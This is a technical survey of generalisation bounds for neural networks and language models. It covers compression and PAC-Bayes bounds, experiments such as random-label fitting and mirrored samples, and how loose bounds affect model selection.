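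If we ignore the δ term, the gap is at most 0.59·√(b/n) for a network compressed to b bits and trained on n examples. The limit is 59 percentage points at one bit per training example, and 5.9 at a hundredth of a bit. If we could compress the digit-reading network described earlier to 860 bits, its bound would fall from 7.6 to 0.071, or 7.1 percentage points. We have to choose the compression format before seeing the data, because otherwise we could invent one that stores the learned network in a single bit.

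Langford also replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a sharper one that allows for the smaller fluctuations of rare errors. It requires the risk L and the training error L̂ to satisfy

L̂·ln(L̂/L) + (1 − L̂)·ln((1 − L̂)/(1 − L)) ≤ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/n

whenever L is above L̂. If the 860-bit network had a training error of 2 per cent, this would limit its risk to 4.6 per cent, compared with 9.1 per cent from the square-root formula.

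The learning algorithm's choices can serve as a description. Langford's microchoice bound counts the options available at each step the algorithm takes, and leaves out options that would have come up only with other data. If a program builds a decision tree in 20 steps, choosing from 100 options each time, the description length is 20·ln 100, or about 92 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most 6.9 percentage points.

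For instructions in plain English, P can be the probability that a language model gives to the instruction after reading a short description of the task. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, used this P when searching for the instruction that best gets the model Gemini 2.0 Flash to recognise hate speech. For the question "Is this hate speech?", ln(1/P) was 17.4 nats. Its training error was 13.1 per cent, its test error was 11.2 per cent, and its bound, with at most 160 training examples, was 46.8 per cent. For a much longer instruction, found by searching for training accuracy alone, ln(1/P) was 83.3 nats. Its training error was lower, at 8.7 per cent, but its test error was 14.1 per cent and its bound was above 100 per cent.

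### A prior over networks

If the weights are real numbers, any exact setting of them usually has probability zero, which makes ln(1/P(h)) infinite. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by covering a randomised model, which draws its weights from a distribution Q each time it makes a prediction. Q may depend on the training data, but we have to fix another distribution P, the prior, before using those data. The standard theorem, due to David McAllester and later tightened by Andreas Maurer, holds for every Q at once:

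average risk ≤ average training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

The averages are over weights drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q/P) under Q, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior P. It is zero if Q equals P, and ln(1/P(h)) if Q always picks the same hypothesis h. The bound holds even if the prior is not a correct belief about the world, but a poor choice of prior makes it loose.

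Suppose P and Q are both normal distributions with standard deviation s for every weight, and training moves the centre of the distribution by a total distance of 10. Then KL(Q‖P) is 10²/(2s²). With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 20 percentage points for s = 0.1 and 7 points for s = 0.3. More noise therefore tightens the bound, as long as the network still classifies its training examples correctly with the noise added.

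Averaging many hypotheses can also add less to a bound's complexity term than selecting one. In an example from Langford's thesis, 10,000 yes-or-no features each agree with the label 75 per cent of the time, independently of one another. If the prior treats all features alike, giving them equal weight adds nothing to the complexity term, while selecting one adds ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. With ten training examples, about 560 features match every label by luck. AdaBoost, an algorithm for combining simple classifiers, then selects only one of these features, which is wrong on a quarter of new examples, whereas a vote of all 10,000 would almost never be wrong. Langford and Shawe-Taylor use the same idea in *PAC-Bayes & Margins* to derive a margin bound that doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses being averaged.

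Langford and Caruana (2001) applied PAC-Bayes to small neural networks. They measured how much noise each weight could tolerate, added noise accordingly, and obtained bounds about ten times tighter than the best ones for networks without noise. In a tutorial, Langford (2005) reported that PAC-Bayes and sample compression bounds had given practical results for support vector machines and neural networks.

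Dziugaite and Roy (2017) extended the method to networks with millions of weights trained on only tens of thousands of examples. They trained the noisy network to minimise the bound itself, and the resulting bounds were no longer vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues (2022) returned to description length. They trained the weights only within a low-dimensional space, rounded the resulting coordinates to a few levels and used the size of the compressed file in the bound.

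### Language models

Bounds are harder to obtain for text because the words in a document depend on one another. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) therefore treated whole documents as the independent examples in the first non-vacuous bounds for large language models. But according to Finzi and colleagues, modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. A useful bound then requires compressing the model more than a hundredfold, which severely damages its performance.

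In another paper, Lotfi and colleagues bound the error token by token instead, which gives them far more observations. They use Azuma's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's for dependent sequences. The penalty is the largest possible loss multiplied by √(C/(2n)), where C is the number of nats needed to describe the model and n is the number of training tokens.

Finzi and colleagues reduce this penalty by accounting for how much the loss varies. At each position in the training text, they compare the loss on the actual next token with the average loss over tokens drawn from the model's own predictions. If these differences are small, the average training loss is a more reliable estimate. The main penalty then falls from order √C to order C, for the same reason that realisable problems allow a rate of d/n instead of √(d/n).

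For a model with N parameters, n training tokens and b bits per parameter, C is approximately (N/n)·b·ln 2. Finzi and colleagues give an example with 20 tokens per parameter, 3 bits per parameter and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, where C is about one ninth. The penalty has four parts.

| Part of the penalty | Formula | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| Model size times the loss from random guessing | C·ln 50,000 | 1.2 |
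| Variation of the loss, Σ | Σ·√C, with Σ about 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Smoothing | √(2C) | 0.5 |
| Rounding the weights | Measured increase in loss | 0.1 |

Together, these parts make up the 1.8 nats mentioned earlier; the training loss is about 2. Using Azuma's inequality would replace the first two parts with about 2.6 nats. Smoothing is necessary because the loss can grow without limit as the probability given to the correct token approaches zero. Finzi and colleagues mix a small uniform probability into every prediction to prevent this.

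They tested the bound on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using each model as it was after training on about 20 tokens per parameter. They left out the largest because rounding its weights to 4 bits failed. For the rest, both the bound and the training loss improved with model size. Their fitted formula for Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters to 0.31 at 7 billion, and never goes below 0.27. The value of 0.1 in the example is therefore optimistic, though correcting it would add less than a tenth of a nat.

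The two largest parts of the penalty don't shrink with scale if bits and tokens per parameter stay the same. Finzi and colleagues argue that C itself should fall, using an estimate of a model's information content from its training curve. They consider a sender and a receiver who start with identical untrained models. The sender transmits the training text token by token, encoding each token with the current model's predictions, and both then train on it. At the end, the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total number of bits sent, minus the number needed to encode the text with the final model, is an estimate of the information in the model.

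For Pythia, this estimate of the model's information grows roughly like the square root of the model's size, so the information per training token falls as models get larger. At the sizes tested, the resulting bounds are looser than those from rounding, but the estimate should become smaller than the rounded file at 20 to 30 billion parameters. The argument isn't fully rigorous, because the final model's encoding might not be the shortest one possible for the text.

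All these token-wise bounds limit the average loss if we redrew each next token of the training text while keeping the words before it. They don't cover new documents, where the preceding words would also differ. The guarantee also applies to the smoothed and rounded model, although its penalty is measured from the original model's training loss.

### Fine-tuned language models

A bound can be much tighter if it has to account only for what fine-tuning changed. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The resulting lower bounds on accuracy were 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's accuracy.

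They first trained a large adapter, which is a set of adjustments to the model's weights, by reinforcement learning. They then trained a much smaller adapter to imitate the resulting model. The smaller adapter has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. They rounded each number to one of five levels and compressed them all to less than a kilobyte. The theorem doesn't depend on how the learner found its hypothesis, so the larger adapter affects the bound only through what the smaller one learned from it.

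Language models also choose words at random, so the same model can get a task right once and wrong the next time. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as part of the input, which makes each answer a fixed function of the task, the random numbers and the adapter. With 64 answers per task, the guarantee subtracts from the measured accuracy

(1 + 1/√64)·√( (b·ln 2 + 2·ln b + ln(3/δ)) / (2m) )

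where b is the adapter's size in bits and m the number of training tasks. The term 2·ln b pays for marking where the file ends. The guarantee subtracts another 2.2 points because Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a random 4,096 of the training tasks. With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these penalties:

| Domain | Training tasks | Adapter size, bits | Total penalty, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
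| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

Each adapter takes less than a fiftieth of a bit per training task. Both the tiny adapter and the large datasets are necessary for tight bounds. With 5,000 tasks, the mathematics penalty would be about 85 points, and a standard adapter on the same model gave vacuous bounds. Training the tiny adapter directly by reinforcement learning, without imitation, lowered the bounds by 15 points on average.

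The guarantee covers only the model with the tiny adapter, which kept 84 to 97 per cent of the accuracy of the model it imitated. It doesn't count the original 4 billion parameters towards the model's complexity, because they were fixed before fine-tuning. It therefore limits how much the adapter could have overfitted the tasks, but doesn't explain why the original model generalises. Leaving out those parameters is valid only if the original model did not learn from the same sample of tasks. Zhu and colleagues used public datasets, so pretraining may have included some of them.

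### Certifying a network without changing it

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error rate of the original network through a simpler model, the surrogate. Whenever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is also wrong or the two disagree. The network's error rate is therefore at most the surrogate's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. They bound the surrogate's error rate separately, and estimating the rate of disagreement requires only unlabelled examples that neither model has trained on.

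They applied this to a small network for MNIST and to ResNet18, a larger image classifier, for CIFAR-10. The table gives limits, in per cent, on the error rates of the unmodified networks. Each part of the bound holds with 99% confidence.

| Method for the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a random subset | 1.8 | 17.4 |
| Pick-To-Learn | 3.9 | 57.1 |
| Compressed adapter | 3.5 | 35.1 |
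| PAC-Bayes | 4.8 | 28.1 |
| Measured test error of the original network | 0.5 | 5.8 |

The bound is looser when the original network is more accurate than its surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate with the compressed adapter had a test error of 15.0 per cent, against 5.8 per cent for the original. The two must therefore disagree on at least 9.1 per cent of the test images, and the bound counts every disagreement as a possible mistake by the original. Even if we knew the surrogate's risk and the disagreement exactly, the bound could not go below about 24 per cent.

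The tightest bounds are held-out bounds, which come from training the surrogate on a random subset and testing it on the remaining labelled examples. The surrogates in the last two methods also did much of their learning before the training that the bound accounts for. For CIFAR-10, Bazinet and colleagues first trained the PAC-Bayes surrogate on 60 or 70 per cent of the training set and centred the prior on the result. This is valid because the bound uses only the remaining examples. But KL(Q‖P) was only 1.6 nats, so the later training hardly changed the distribution.

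*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) also leaves the model unchanged. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates a language model's internal state with a few features from a large dictionary. The bound depends on the number of possible selections of features instead of the number of model parameters. For Gemma-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, the bound on the loss is 13.6 bits per token, compared with 18.0 for random guessing. The measured loss with the approximation in place was 6.4 bits.

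However, the 70,000 text sequences used in the bound were drawn after the language model and the autoencoder were fixed. Hoeffding's inequality for a single hypothesis therefore applies directly to the original model and adds only about 0.09 bits to its measured loss. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge that this bound would be tighter, but prefer their own because it relates generalisation to the model's internal features.

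The selection also wasn't very sparse, since it contained about 16,000 of the dictionary's 16,384 features. The formula for the bound greatly overestimates the number of possible selections of that size, and an exact count would reduce that part of the penalty from 6.5 bits to about 2.2. Even then, the bound would cover only a finished model's performance on text like the held-out sample, not how much the model overfitted its original training text.

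## Can such bounds explain why large neural networks generalise?

A bound that guarantees that one trained network generalises doesn't necessarily explain why training produces such networks. An explanation must also account for cases where the same training leads to a large gap between training and test error. Several well-known kinds of bound don't meet this requirement, no matter how benign the data are.

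### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained an image classifier with 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. It correctly classified all of the training images and 86 per cent of the test images. They then replaced every training label with a random one and trained the same network with the same settings. It again fitted every training label, but its test accuracy was 10 per cent, the same as guessing among ten classes. Changing only the labels widened the gap between training and test accuracy from 14 percentage points to 90.

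Any valid bound on the generalisation gap that takes the same value for true and random labels must therefore be at least 90 points. This applies to the VC and Rademacher complexity bounds, neither of which uses the true labels. Zhang and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about uniform stability, a measure of how much replacing one training example can change a learner's loss. A uniformly stable learner would have a small gap on random labels too.

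Training might still draw on a small effective class, if it can reach only a few of the functions the network's weights could represent. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the random-label experiment counts against this. Learning from a small class keeps training error close to risk. With random labels the risk is 90 per cent, so training error would also have to be high, but it was zero.

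Explicit regularisation, meaning deliberate measures against overfitting, doesn't explain the result either. Training with randomly cropped images and a penalty on large weights raised test accuracy only from 86 to 89 per cent.

The experiment doesn't rule out bounds that depend on the trained network or on how the labels relate to the inputs, such as the bound based on compressed size. Random labels for 50,000 images in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, so a network that reproduces them all can't, on average, be compressed to fewer bits than that. Its bound on the gap is then at least 107 points, which is vacuous, as it should be for random labels. A network that fits the true labels may compress to far fewer bits and have a much smaller bound.

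### Bounds that grow with the training set

Many later bounds depend on the sizes of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter, in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019), tested how two such bounds change with the number of training examples, n. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, updating the weights after every example. They stopped training once the correct class's score exceeded every other score by at least 10 on 99 per cent of the training images.

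As the number of examples n increased, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but both bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, going from 128 to 32,768 examples would reduce the error by a factor of 11 and increase the bounds by a factor of at least 43.

The bounds have √n in the denominator, but their numerators also grow with n. One factor in the numerator is the product, over all layers, of the most that each layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. This product grew roughly in proportion to n, which is enough to make a bound grow like √n instead of shrinking like 1/√n. A second factor, the distance training moved the weights from their starting values, also grew.

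The result depends on the training settings, since the bounds behaved better when Nagarajan and Kolter trained with larger batches of examples. Bounds based on the number of parameters fall like 1/√n for a fixed network, although they are vacuous at these sample sizes. The experiment therefore shows that replacing the parameter count with a property of the trained weights can make a bound scale worse with n.

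### A classifier that fails on a mirrored sample

Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a problem in which no bound based on two-sided uniform convergence can work, even if it covers only the classifiers that the algorithm actually returns. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which determine its label of +1 or −1, and D noise coordinates, which are independent of the label and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The learner is a linear classifier that starts with all weights at zero and takes one training step, so its weight vector is the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

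The signal coordinates add up consistently, and their size is set so that they contribute 4 to the correct label's score on any input. The noise coordinates add up to a record of the training noise. This record contributes about 32 on a training input, because it includes that input's own noise, but almost nothing on a new input, whose noise is unrelated.

We can also mirror the training sample by reversing the sign of every noise coordinate and leaving the signal and labels unchanged. The memorised noise then contributes about −32 to the score. The table gives the scores for 1,000 training examples and a million noise coordinates. A positive total means a correct prediction.

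| Input | Signal | Noise (standard deviation about 1) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the training sample | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| New | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| From the mirrored sample | 4 | −32 | −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right and misclassifies only about 0.004 per cent of new inputs, but it misclassifies every example in the mirrored sample.

The noise is symmetric around zero, so the mirrored sample is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound that holds with 95 per cent probability may exclude a set of samples with a total probability of 5 per cent. On every remaining sample, it must hold for every classifier learned from any of the remaining samples. At most another 5 per cent of samples have a mirror image in the excluded set, so for about 90 per cent, both the sample and its mirror image remain. A classifier learned from one of these samples typically has a risk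 of 0.004 per cent but an error of 100 per cent on the mirror image, and the bound must be nearly 100 points to cover that gap.

Ignoring each classifier's own bad sample would not help, because that sample is another classifier's training sample. Restricting the class further would not help either, because nearly all its classifiers already have very low risk.

In this construction the signal gets weaker as n grows, and the number of noise coordinates must grow faster than n. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore ran an experiment with a fixed distribution. The inputs lay on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the task was to tell which sphere an input came from. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on about 4,000 to 65,000 examples. The test error fell roughly as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and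 changed its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points.

The decision boundary ran between the spheres in most places but bulged around the training points. The paper conjectures that large networks learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny irregularities, which hurt uniform convergence but have little effect on the risk.

### One-sided bounds and least-norm fits

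Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, object that uniform convergence fails here in a harmless direction, because a good classifier performs badly on the mirrored sample. A guarantee of low risk only has to rule out bad classifiers that perform well on their training data, which is all a one-sided bound does. In the linear example, a one-sided bound holds trivially because almost every classifier the algorithm returns has low risk. But we know this only from calculating the risk directly, so the bound adds no explanation. Nagarajan and Kolter also argue that existing PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in their examples, even though these bounds are usually stated as one-sided.

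Bartlett and Long prove a different limit, on guarantees of low risk. They study linear regression with more features than examples, where many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the learner picks the shortest. For some input distributions, this learner predicts well even though it fits all the noise in the labels. This is called benign overfitting.

Their theorem covers any bound on the excess risk that depends only on the learned function, the sample size and δ. The bound must be valid for every distribution whose tails are no heavier than those of a standard normal distribution, and doubling the sample must not increase it by more than a constant factor. They construct ordinary-looking distributions, with normally distributed inputs, on which the true excess risk is at most of order 1/√n, but for most large sample sizes the bound exceeds a fixed constant at least half the time.

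The proof compares this benign source with one that has a limited number of distinct inputs, so that many test inputs have already appeared in training. On an input that appeared once, the learner outputs the noisy label from training. Its expected squared error is then twice the noise variance, while the best possible rule's equals the variance. The excess risk therefore stays above a constant. Bartlett and Long match the noise in the two sources so that the learned functions look the same. A bound that holds for the source with repeated inputs must be large, so it is also large for the benign source.

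The theorem shows that no property of the learned function alone, including the length of its weight vector, is enough to certify benign overfitting across such a broad family of distributions. It doesn't cover bounds that also use the training inputs, which could reveal the repetitions.

Noise also limits how small a bound on the gap can be for any classifier that fits its training data perfectly. If 20 per cent of the labels are wrong at random, the classifier's risk is at least 20 per cent and its training error is zero, so the gap is at least 20 points. With two equally common labels, a bound of 25 points would still be informative, so Sterkenburg and colleagues go too far in concluding that such bounds must be vacuous. But the bound would have to be accurate to within a few points, and few bounds for neural networks are.

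### Uniform convergence for a simpler model

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, apply uniform convergence to a simpler surrogate for the learned model. The gap of the learned model is the sum of three differences:

- the learned model's risk minus the surrogate's risk
- the surrogate's risk minus its training error
- the surrogate's training error minus the learned model's training error.

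Uniform convergence only needs to bound the difference between the surrogate's risk and its training error. In the linear example, the surrogate could be the same classifier with its noise weights set to zero. This difference is then easy to bound because the surrogate has only a few parameters, and its training error is zero. We can calculate the remaining term, the effect of the memorised noise on new inputs, directly, and it is 0.004 percentage points.

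For least-norm regression, Negrea and colleagues use a surrogate model with the weights the learner would have found if the labels had contained no noise. Under the conditions on the inputs that make overfitting benign, they prove that uniform convergence fails for the original model but holds for the surrogate. The surrogate's training error on the noisy labels is roughly the variance of the noise, which accounts for most of the original model's generalisation gap. They show separately that fitting the noise adds little to the risk.

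This answers the objection that uniform convergence is useless for such models, but it explains only part of their success. The rest of the argument uses knowledge of the input distribution, and nobody can compute the noise-free surrogate from real data. Nagarajan and Kolter had already considered removing the noise weights, and argued that a bound for the simplified classifier would not fully explain why the original generalises.

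Bazinet and colleagues avoid the mirrored-sample problem by comparing the network with its surrogate on fresh examples, where memorised noise rarely changes predictions. But measuring how the network behaves on new data doesn't explain why it behaves that way.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures Are Nowhere to Be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024) prove a more general limit that doesn't depend on uniform convergence. They call a bound uniformly tight if, with high probability, it is close to the true risk for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution. They define the overparameterised setting as one where the sample is too small for any algorithm to learn every target in the class. In that setting, no bound computed only from the training sample, the learned hypothesis and the class can be uniformly tight.

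The no-free-lunch construction shows why. It uses n examples drawn from 2n equally likely inputs, whose true labels are set by coin tosses. A learner that always returns the same hypothesis has zero risk if that hypothesis happens to be the true one. A learner that picks at random among all hypotheses that fit the sample has an expected risk of at least 1/4.

Both learners can return the same hypothesis from the same sample, and in that case the bound has the same value for both. That value must be at least about 1/4 to be valid for the random learner, which makes the bound loose for the lucky one. Even an estimate that could err in either direction would be wrong by at least about 1/8 for one of them. Gastpar and colleagues show that this problem affects a large share of the combinations of learners and targets.

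A bound that also took the learning algorithm into account could be used to identify the learner that always returns the same hypothesis. But an algorithm that learns some targets well must favour them, and a small sample may fit both a favoured target and others. If the algorithm returns the favoured one, its risk may be zero or very high, depending on which target produced the data. In one example with 11 labels, the risk is always either 0 or 10/11, and no estimate based on the algorithm and the sample comes within 0.45 of it more than about 60 per cent of the time. Choosing between the two values by coin toss would be right half the time.

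Gastpar and colleagues recommend that people who propose new bounds say which distributions or algorithms they expect them to be tight for. They acknowledge that others may not consider uniform tightness important, since we can check how tight a bound is for the network we have trained. Their theorem rules out a formula that is accurate for all networks and all data, so when a bound is tight, part of the reason must be that the algorithm suits the data. The theorem doesn't imply that a bound is loose for any particular network on real images.

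### Soft preferences for simple solutions

Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that existing theory already describes such a match. In his view, a learner can avoid overfitting even with a very large hypothesis class, by preferring some hypotheses to others without excluding any. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

His simplest example is a polynomial of high degree, trained with a penalty that increases with the power of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner returns a straight line, because higher powers would add to the penalty without improving the fit. If the data are pure noise, the same learner uses the higher powers to fit them. In tests on three regression problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15, at every sample size.

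Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random labels using a Gaussian process, a method that dates from the 1990s and earlier and has no trained layers. The Gaussian process fitted every CIFAR-10 training label, and its test error rose steadily as more labels became random. Neural networks are therefore not the only models that can fit noise and still generalise from the remaining signal.

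The Occam's razor and PAC-Bayes bounds use the prior to account for a preference for some solutions over others, so they can be small for true labels and vacuous for random ones. Wilson cites a bound of 16.6 per cent on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of parameters, which counters the claim that no formal measure can show such networks to be simple.

The argument from the mirrored sample also applies to the Occam's razor bound. Hoeffding's inequality limits deviations in both directions, so the bound also limits how far a classifier's error on a sample can rise above its risk. In the linear example, the error on the mirrored sample is almost 100 percentage points above the risk. The bound must therefore be nearly vacuous for most of the classifiers that have memorised noise, whatever file format we fix in advance. A small bound is possible only for a simplified version of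 such a classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that bounds for compressed networks may succeed because compression removes the memorised noise.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?*, identify another limit. For most PAC-Bayes bounds, the best achievable value depends only on how much probability the prior gives to each level of training error. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a penalty of 10 percentage points in the standard theorem allows a KL term of about 990 nats. Models with low training error must then have a total prior probability of at least about 10^(−430). A prior that labels images at random falls far short of this, as it would get all 50,000 labels right with a probability of only 10^(−50,000).

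The bound doesn't explain why a prior chosen before training would favour good models so strongly. In many of the tightest published results, researchers train the prior on part of the data, as Bazinet and colleagues did for CIFAR-10. Picard-Weibel and colleagues note that these bounds are usually close to the bound we would get by stopping after training the prior and using the rest of the data as a test set.

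Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of the word "simplicity". A model's description length depends on the file format, so a model that is short in one format can be long in another. They argue that no theorem shows that simple individual models generalise better, and that compression bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data happen to be compressible. The bounds remain valid if we fix the format in advance, but they don't explain why real data have patterns that networks can describe briefly.

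Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, illustrate the problem with whole numbers from 0 to 18, where arithmetic starts again from 0 after 18. Suppose an unknown function maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The function x and a cubic function both fit these data, but x maps 0 to 0 and the cubic maps it to 9. Each belongs to a class of just 361 functions, so the bound for finite classes is the same for both and doesn't explain why we prefer x.

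One proposed answer builds on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that combines the predictions of all possible programs and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length is measured relative to the information the learner already has, so a program that uses a known fact or existing software can be short. Another predictor can provably do better than this method only to the extent that it already contains information about the data.

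This gives a reason for choosing one description language over another, a choice Wilson takes as given. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and Ebtekar and colleagues say there is only preliminary evidence that current AI systems approximate it. They also say it is unclear whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks.

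## When does the looseness of a bound change which model is chosen?

An engineer often needs only to pick the best of several models, and doesn't need to explain why it generalises or know its exact error. Even a very loose bound can be good enough for this, because only the order of the models matters. But if the bound is much looser for some models than for others, it can rank them in the wrong order.

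Structural risk minimisation is the standard way to use a bound to choose a model. The learner takes a series of hypothesis classes, each containing the last, such as polynomials of degree at most 1, 2, 3 and so on. It finds the hypothesis with the lowest training error in each class, adds a penalty for the complexity of the class, and returns the hypothesis with the smallest total. The penalty is usually close to a distribution-free bound on the generalisation gap, so the total is roughly an upper limit on the risk.

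Here is an invented example with two models, in which all figures are percentages or percentage points.

| | Simple model | Complex model |
|---|---|---|
| Training error | 6 | 3 |
| Penalty | 2 | 8 |
| Bound on the risk | 8 | 11 |
| True gap | 0.2 | 1 |
| Test error | 6.2 | 4 |

Structural risk minimisation selects the simple model because it has the lower bound, although the complex model makes about a third fewer mistakes. The penalty exceeds the true gap by 1.8 points for the simple model and by 7 for the complex one. If the excess were the same for both, it would not affect the choice. With an excess of 50 points each, for instance, the bounds would be 56.2 and 54 per cent. Both would be vacuous for two equally common labels, since guessing gives an error of 50 per cent, but the complex model would be selected.

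Slack proportional to the gap doesn't cancel. If the penalties were ten times the true gaps, they would be 2 and 10 points, and the simple model would be chosen again. Because richer classes usually have larger gaps, a penalty that overstates every gap by the same factor favours models that are too simple. If all the models fit their training data equally well, however, multiplying every penalty by the same factor doesn't change their order.

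If the bound holds for every model, choosing the model with the lowest bound raises the risk above the best model's by at most the slack in the best model's bound. This is because the selected model's risk is at most its own bound, which is no higher than the best model's bound. In the example, the slack is 7 points and the increase in risk is 2.2.

A valid bound can also contain no information about the models. A commenter on the blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* gives the example of bounding the error rate of a model with parameter θ by 1 + θ². This bound always holds, and minimising it sets θ to zero whatever the data. Another commenter reports that as a setting of the learner varies, bounds computed from training data often follow a different curve from the true error, so the two are lowest at different settings. The post's author agrees that this can happen, but replies that minimising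 a tight bound is safer than minimising a loose one.

### An experiment with a hundred intervals

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997), in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*, tested a bound-based selection method on a problem where they could calculate the true risk exactly. The inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true label alternated over 100 intervals of equal width. In the main experiment, 20 per cent of the training labels were wrong. Hypothesis class d contained the classifiers whose label changes at most d times, so its VC dimension was d. An efficient algorithm found the classifier with the lowest training error in each class, which left only d to be chosen.

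The bound-based rule was a version of Vapnik's "guaranteed risk minimization". With n examples and training error L̂, it chooses the d that minimises

L̂ + (d/n)·(1 + √(1 + L̂·n/d))

Vapnik's original version multiplies d by a further factor of ln(2n/d) + 1 to protect against a learner that returns the worst of the rules with the lowest training error. Kearns and colleagues left this factor out because it made the method uncompetitive. To see why, suppose that on 2,000 examples a rule with one label change has a training error of 50 per cent, and a rule with 100 changes has a training error of 20 per cent, equal to the noise rate.

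| Label changes | Total without the factor | Total with the factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 55% |
| 100 | 36% | 75% |

The protection against the worst case reverses the order, and the original formula prefers a rule that is little better than guessing.

Even without the factor, the penalty was too large for small samples. With 500 examples, the method chose about 40 label changes, and it reached 100 only at about 1,500 examples. Kearns and colleagues compared it with a method based on minimum description length, which picks the rule that takes the fewest bits to write down together with a list of its mistakes. This second method erred in the opposite direction, choosing about 200 changes with 500 examples, enough to fit every wrong label.

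Which method did better depended on the sample size. Below about 1,000 examples, description length gave the lower error, because fitting the noise did less harm than missing real intervals. Between about 1,000 and 2,500 examples, the bound-based method was clearly better, and after that the two were similar. Halving the bound's penalty reduced the error on small samples but made the method fit noise on larger ones.

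The third method was to train on 90 per cent of the examples and choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the other 10 per cent. It was never the best of the three, but it stayed fairly close to the best at every sample size.

### Why no fixed penalty suits every problem

Suppose a constant rule has a training error of 20 per cent, and a rule whose complexity is half the sample size has a training error of zero. The constant rule is the better choice if the true label is constant and a fifth of the labels are wrong, but the complex rule is better if the labels follow an intricate pattern that it has found. A method that uses only the training error, the complexity and the sample size must make the same choice in both cases.

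Kearns and colleagues prove a theorem based on this idea. For any sample size and any penalty of this kind, there are two problems, and on at least one of them a learner that uses the penalty has an error a fixed amount above the best available. Choosing with held-out data works well on both. They acknowledge that they tuned the two problems to the sample size, and that one has an unusually abrupt learning curve.

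A penalty computed from the data can distinguish cases that a fixed penalty can't. Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi, in *Model Selection and Error Estimation*, show how to build a penalty from any risk estimate that rarely falls far below the true risk. The penalty is the estimate minus the training error, plus a small term for the number of classes compared. Each class has an approximation error and an expected penalty. The selected model's expected risk exceeds that of the best possible rule by at most the smallest sum of these two across the classes, plus another small term. A tighter estimate therefore improves the guarantee.

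One penalty is the largest difference between the error rates of any single hypothesis in the class on the two halves of the training data. To calculate it, we flip all the labels in one half and find the lowest error e that any hypothesis achieves on the altered data. The penalty is then 1 − 2e, so if the lowest error is 45 per cent, the penalty is 10 percentage points. Like Rademacher complexity, it can be small even if the VC dimension is large.

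### Do complexity measures rank neural networks correctly?

Large networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so the penalty alone determines how the bound ranks them. Multiplying the penalty by a positive constant then doesn't change the ranking, and even a vacuous bound could rank the networks well if it rose and fell with the true generalisation gap.

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 complexity measures in this way. They varied seven training settings, including depth, width and learning rate, with three values each. They trained the resulting 2,187 networks on CIFAR-10 to about the same low training loss. Repetitions and a second dataset brought the total above 10,000 networks.

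Each measure's score was its rank correlation with the generalisation gap. This correlation is the share of pairs of networks that the measure orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly.

| Measure | Rank correlation with the gap |
|---|---|
| True gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points | 0.71 |
| Best sharpness measure in the main results | 0.48 |
| Path norm, a measure of the weights along paths through the network | 0.37 |
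| VC dimension | −0.25 |
| Bound based on how far each layer can stretch its input | −0.54 |

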